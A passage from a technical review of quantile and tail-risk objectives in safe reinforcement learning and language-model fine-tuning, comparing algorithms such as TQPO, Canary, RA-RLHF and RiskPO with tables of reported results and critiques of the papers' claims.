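This needs no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. As in QPO, the policy update leaves out the density. The omission does little harm here because λ compensates for the missing factor by adjusting until the agent meets the limit. The paper's formula for the policy update has the wrong sign. It subtracts λ when the cost is at or below $q$, which would penalise safe behaviour.

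TQPO penalises episodes above the current quantile, while Chow and colleagues penalise those that reach the limit. Early in training, nearly every episode may exceed the limit, and a penalty on every episode doesn't help the agent learn which actions to avoid. Even then, TQPO separates the worst 5% or 10% from the rest.

The "tilt" in TQPO's name refers to the update of λ. Suppose the limit is 15 and the 95th percentile of the cost starts at 100. With a fixed rate η, each early update adds 85η to the fine. Once the agent is safe, an update can subtract at most 15η, because the cost can't go below 0. It therefore takes nearly six updates to undo one early increase, and in the meantime the agent is more cautious than necessary. TQPO uses different rates for increases and decreases:

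$$\eta_+ = \frac{F + \delta}{1+\delta}, \qquad \eta_- = \frac{1 - F + \delta}{1+\delta}$$

Here $F$ is the estimated share of recent quantiles that are within the limit, and δ is a small constant. If δ = 0.1 and the agent has never been safe, $\eta_+$ is about 0.09 and $\eta_-$ is 1. An early update then adds about 8 to the fine, while a single safe update can subtract up to 15. The two rates are equal when half of the quantiles are within the limit.

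Li, Ruan and Geng prove that TQPO converges to the optimal policy if the objective has a single peak for any fixed λ, and if the quantile estimate changes fastest and the penalty changes slowest. As with QPO, the single-peak condition generally doesn't hold for neural networks.

They compared TQPO with QCPO on nearly the same robot tasks, with a cost limit of 15 and five seeds:

| Task and required safety | Return, QCPO | Safe episodes, QCPO | Return, TQPO | Safe episodes, TQPO |
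|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 90% | 8.6 | 92% | 16.1 | 89% |
| Simple, 95% | 2.1 | 97% | 14.2 | 95% |
| Dynamic, 90% | 10.0 | 91% | 14.4 | 90% |
| Dynamic, 95% | 3.5 | 97% | 12.5 | 94% |
| Gremlin, 90% | 0.33 | 92% | 0.77 | 90% |
| Gremlin, 95% | −1.43 | 94% | −0.66 | 93% |

TQPO earned higher returns in all six cases. The researchers state that it fully meets the safety requirements, but it fell one or two percentage points short in three cases, while QCPO fell short in one. Still, differences this small can't explain TQPO's much higher returns on the simple and dynamic tasks.

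The table also shows how much the return lost to a stricter safety requirement depends on the algorithm. Raising the requirement from 90% to 95% lowered QCPO's return by 6.5 on both the simple and dynamic tasks, but lowered TQPO's by only 1.9 on each. Most of QCPO's loss was therefore not necessary to meet the stricter requirement.

In further tests at the 95% level, TQPO without the tilt earned 10.3 on the simple task and 5.3 on the dynamic one. The tilt therefore accounts for most of the improvement over QCPO on the dynamic task. On both tasks, fixed rates of 0.2 for increases and 0.8 for decreases gave nearly the full return, but only 92% of episodes were safe.

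### Newer methods for rare violations

Strict cost limits leave few violations to learn from. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits a generalised Pareto distribution, as Pérez Mendoza and Godin did, but to all costs above the average. It then uses this distribution to estimate a high quantile. For example, if the average cost is 10, 40% of episodes exceed it, and the fitted scale and shape are 5 and 0.2, the estimated 95th percentile is about 22.9, which is within a limit of 25. The paper's algorithm, EVO, also reuses episodes from earlier policies and replays extreme ones more often.

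On simulated driving and walking tasks with six seeds, EVO stayed within the cost limit and earned about as much as CPO, a standard algorithm that limits the average cost. Replacing the fitted tail with a constant quantile constraint also kept the agent within the limit but lowered its return. Gao and colleagues describe EVO as having zero violations, but their training curves show the average cost, not the share of episodes that broke the limit, and their zero-violation guarantee also concerns the average. EVO's tail model starts at the average cost, which is a low threshold, and they acknowledge that the fit can be poor if the threshold isn't high enough.

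Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating the tail. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a high cost using only its mean $\mu_C$ and standard deviation $\sigma_C$. The cost exceeds $d$ with probability at most ε if

$$\mu_C + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1}\;\sigma_C \le d$$

At ε = 0.02, the average cost has to be seven standard deviations below the limit, whereas about two would be enough for a normal distribution. In return, the guarantee holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Every episode with a cost also helps to estimate the mean and standard deviation, but this advantage disappears if nearly all episodes have zero cost.

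Tangri and Calliess compared their algorithm, Canary, with several others on three tasks with 30 seeds. In EcoAnt a walking robot has a limited battery, in PointGoal a robot avoids hazards, and IcyLake is a version of FrozenLake in which icy tiles add to the cost. The table shows how often each agent broke the limit in the second half of training, when the target was 2%, and its average return:

| Task | PPO, no limit | CPO, fined violations | CPO, CVaR limit | Canary |
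|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 69.4%; 1,321 | 3.0%; 203 | 3.8%; 123 | 0.2%; 81 |
| PointGoal | 51.2%; 69.0 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 1.1%; 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 30.8%; 1.00 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 2.0%; 0.93 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

Canary was the only method whose average violation rate was below 2% on all three tasks. Its return on EcoAnt was 94% lower than PPO's, but PPO exceeded the battery limit in most episodes, so its return isn't a realistic benchmark for an agent that has to respect the limit. CPO with penalised violations is a better comparison. Its return was 203, and it broke the limit only slightly more often than allowed, whereas Canary's return was 81 at a tenth of the allowed rate. Much of that difference probably comes from Canary being more cautious than it needed to be. The comparison didn't include QCPO or TQPO.

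Some of the caution was justified, because the costs were far from normally distributed. Canary's average cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 below it on PointGoal. If costs were normally distributed, the agent would break the limit about once in a billion episodes on EcoAnt and once in three million on PointGoal. The actual rate was about two million times higher on EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher on PointGoal.

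## Have tail objectives been used to train language models?

Researchers have trained language models on CVaR and on other averages that give extra weight to low scores. But no one appears to have published work on training one to maximise a single low quantile, such as the 10th percentile.

### Bad answers and hard prompts

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each answer is an episode: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives when the answer is complete. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like the answer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Designers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because odd text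 sometimes gets a high score. The return of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

$$G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Standard fine-tuning maximises the average of $G$ over prompts and answers. For a tail objective, the designer has to decide whether "the worst cases" are the worst of many answers to one prompt or the worst answers across all prompts. Suppose 20% of prompts are hard, and compare two models:

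| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | 10th percentile over all answers | 10th percentile for each prompt, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | Always 8 | Always 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Erratic model | 8 in 80% of answers, 3 in the rest | 8 in 80% of answers, 3 in the rest | 3 | 3 |

The two models have the same distribution of scores over all answers, so no quantile of that distribution can distinguish hard prompts from unreliable behaviour. If 3 is the best possible score on a hard prompt, the 10th percentile over all answers can't rise above 3, and the objective doesn't reward the model for answering easy prompts more reliably. Taking the percentile for each prompt avoids this but requires several answers per prompt. The percentile over all answers is still the right measure for an operator who wants to know how many conversations go badly, whatever the reason.

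### Training on the lowest-scoring answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) applied CVaR to language models. In its method, RA-RLHF, the model writes one answer to each prompt in a batch and is updated with PPO on the answers with the lowest returns. Training starts with the full batch, so that the model first learns what a good answer looks like, and gradually narrows to the worst share α.

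Since each answer in the batch belongs to a different prompt, this selects hard prompts as well as bad answers. Chaudhary and colleagues partly intended this, because they wanted the model to concentrate on hazardous prompts. But *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes RA-RLHF's objective as a separate CVaR for each prompt, which doesn't match the algorithm.

The RA-RLHF experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and two others were to continue online text without toxic language. The table shows average scores over three seeds on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

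| Task | Standard fine-tuning | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain on film reviews is only about two standard errors, but the other two gains are clearer. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the film-review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 with a single seed. These figures measure how the models perform on hostile prompts, not how bad the worst of many answers to one prompt would be.

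Chaudhary and colleagues also report that RA-RLHF had a higher average score than standard fine-tuning across all prompts. This is surprising for a method that doesn't aim at the average, but the scores leave out the penalty for drifting from the original model, so RA-RLHF may have scored higher partly by drifting further. Its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on film reviews. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

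### One model for many risk levels

The risk-conditioned method, published in September 2026, does use a separate CVaR for each prompt. It trains one model that takes the risk level as an input:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))\big]$$

where $Y$ is an answer that the model writes to prompt $x$ at level α. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts with a risk level for each, and write several answers to every prompt.
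2. Use a second network to predict a threshold $\eta(x,\alpha)$, which should approach the α-quantile of the returns for that prompt.
3. Score each answer as $\eta - \max(\eta - G,\,0)/\alpha$. With α = 0.2 and a threshold of 5, any return of 5 or more scores 5, while a return of 3 scores 5 − 2/0.2 = −5.
4. Make high-scoring answers more likely, with a small correction for the drift penalty. Update the threshold as in quantile regression.

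The threshold depends on the prompt, so a return of 3 doesn't count against the model on prompts where 3 is normal. A small network converts the risk level α into weights for mixing five sets of extra parameters in the model's attention layers, which adds about 1% to the model's size. Writing α into the prompt worked less well.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, and the researchers ran further tests on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two tasks were the film reviews and RealToxicityPrompts. In the third, the model had to avoid harmful answers in 19 categories. The researchers trained at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The table gives the CVaR of the scores at two of those levels, averaged over five seeds:

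| Model | Harm, 0.2 | Harm, 0.8 | Reviews, 0.2 | Reviews, 0.8 | Toxicity, 0.2 | Toxicity, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| RA-RLHF at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| RA-RLHF at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| RA-RLHF, one model per level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
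| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The single model nearly matches a set of models that were each trained at their own level. The loss in average performance is harder to judge because the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned for the average. The closest measure to the average in the table is CVaR at 0.8, which leaves out only the best fifth of answers. On film reviews, training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised the CVaR at 0.2 from 0.29 to 0.66 and lowered the CVaR at 0.8 from 0.89 to 0.79. On the other two tasks, the model trained at 0.1 did better at both levels, so the model trained at 0.9 was probably not close to its own optimum.

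Some of the standard deviations the paper lists for the model without fine-tuning are probably wrong, because they are the same in all three tasks even though the tasks use very different scales.

### When answers are right or wrong

If a checker scores each answer 1 or 0, averaging the 10th-percentile score for each question over many questions gives the share of questions that the model gets right more than 90% of the time. This average is a sensible way to report reliability, but it gives the model little to learn from on harder questions.

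*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) worked around the problem by grouping questions into bundles of five and scoring each bundle by its number of right answers. The 10th percentile of that number is 1 if the model gets each question right half the time and 3 if it gets each right 80% of the time, so the percentile now rises as the model improves. But all five answers share one score, so training also makes a right answer in a bad bundle less likely.

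RiskPO gives extra weight to the lowest fifth of bundle scores, normal weight to the middle three-fifths and none to the top fifth. It tracks the two boundaries with the same running quantile estimate as QPO. RiskPO aims to improve the model on hard questions, so it matters less here that low scores can come from either hard questions or unlucky answers.

They compared RiskPO with GRPO, a widely used method that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same question. On six sets of difficult mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.7% with RiskPO, 40.4% with GRPO and 43.9% with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. RiskPO solved three more problems than DAPO on two small sets from the AIME competition, which accounts for 60% of its lead over DAPO. During training, RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same average reward, but RiskPO did better in the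 lower tail. On two easier sets, RiskPO averaged 68.3% with bundles of five and 65.8% without bundles, while GRPO averaged 66.6%.

Parmas and colleagues also tested OrderGrad on mathematics, but there they aimed at the best answers, training Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the average of the top two of every four answers. Compared with GRPO, this raised the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts by 9.2 and 2.2 percentage points respectively. That helps someone who can check many answers and keep a right one, but it doesn't make a single answer more dependable.

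One of their experiments did target an unfavourable tail, the longest answers. They penalised only the two longest of every four answers. This eliminated extremely long answers and kept success rates nearly as high, whereas GRPO with a length penalty on every answer collapsed to producing very short, poor answers.

### Limits on harm and disagreement between raters

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) maximises average reward but uses the tail in a constraint on harm. A separate model assigns each answer a cost, and the paper's method, RAD, compares the quantiles of that cost, over all prompts and answers, with those of the original model. A designer can weight the high-cost quantiles more heavily, and putting nearly all the weight near one quantile would approximate a constraint on that quantile alone. In the paper's tests, RAD produced less harmful answers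 than a method that limits the average cost, with competitive helpfulness.

The constraint adds up the improvements but ignores the quantiles that get worse. Suppose every answer from the original model costs 10, while the new model's answers cost 0 in 90% of cases and 100 in the rest. With equal weights on all quantiles, RAD counts an improvement of 9, although the average cost hasn't changed and the worst tenth of answers cost ten times as much. Weighting the high-cost quantiles more heavily reduces this problem.

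People can also disagree about the same answer. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict 19 quantiles of the ratings an answer might get. The model combines qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness by adding their weighted quantiles, which is correct only if the ratings rise and fall together. Dorka then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B to maximise the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the predicted ratings $r$, which penalises low ratings most. The predicted 5th to 25th percentiles were higher than after ordinary training and the average was about the same, but these results were measured with the same reward model used to train both policies.

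### Quantiles with another purpose

Many papers on language models mention quantiles without aiming at a low one. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) subtracts a quantile of the rewards for a question from each answer's reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the model learns only from right answers on hard questions and only from wrong answers on easy ones. Making right answers more likely makes wrong ones less likely, so both push the model in the same direction on average, and the goal is still the average reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses the same idea but puts the boundary between hard and easy at a success rate of τ for the τ-quantile. The boundary should be 1 − τ, which equals τ only for the median.

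Other methods rescale the reward. *InfAlign* (2024) compares each score with those of the original model's answers to the same prompt, then adjusts the result for how people will use the model, such as generating several answers and picking the best. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses quantile rewards to train on absolute scores instead of comparisons between answers. Neither method targets a low percentile, but a designer who wanted to could use InfAlign's comparison to separate hard prompts from bad answers, because a score of 3 ranks in the middle on a prompt where the original model usually gets 3.

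A confidence level is also easy to mistake for a quantile level. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) guarantees, with high probability, that the average cost is within a limit, but a model that meets this guarantee can still occasionally write a very harmful answer. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) does target risk, but its nested objective applies the risk measure at every token.

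### When the score is wrong

A tail objective concentrates training on the answers with the lowest scores, including those that the reward model has scored wrongly. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the reward model gives very low scores to all of them and to 2% of the harmless answers. About two-thirds of the answers in the tail are then harmless, and training on them teaches the language model to avoid acceptable text. The tail also leaves out any harmful answers that the reward model scores highly.

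High scores can also be misleading. One of Chaudhary and colleagues' prompts calls a film awful and ends with "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", then wrote about college. The continuation raised the score from −2.99 to 0.69, although the text makes little sense.

A second judge helps to detect such errors. In the risk-conditioned experiments, the researchers had another language model, Gemma 4, compare the answers. On the harm task at level 0.2, Gemma 4 never chose the model without fine-tuning over the risk-conditioned model, but it chose the separately trained RA-RLHF model over the risk-conditioned one in 56% of cases. These results broadly agree with the original scores, but two automatic judges can make the same mistake, and the researchers say human evaluation is still needed.

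Training can also account for the reward model's uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to give each answer a range of scores. The training reward was a random number from the range, and the midpoint served as the true score. Accounting for the width of the range reduced the risk of a bad result, but it helped less when the widths were similar, because they then gave little indication of which scores to distrust.

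Very rare failures may never appear in the training data. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore trains a sampler to produce low-reward answers more often than the model normally would, which gives the model more chances to learn from them. The method still depends on the reward model giving bad answers low scores.
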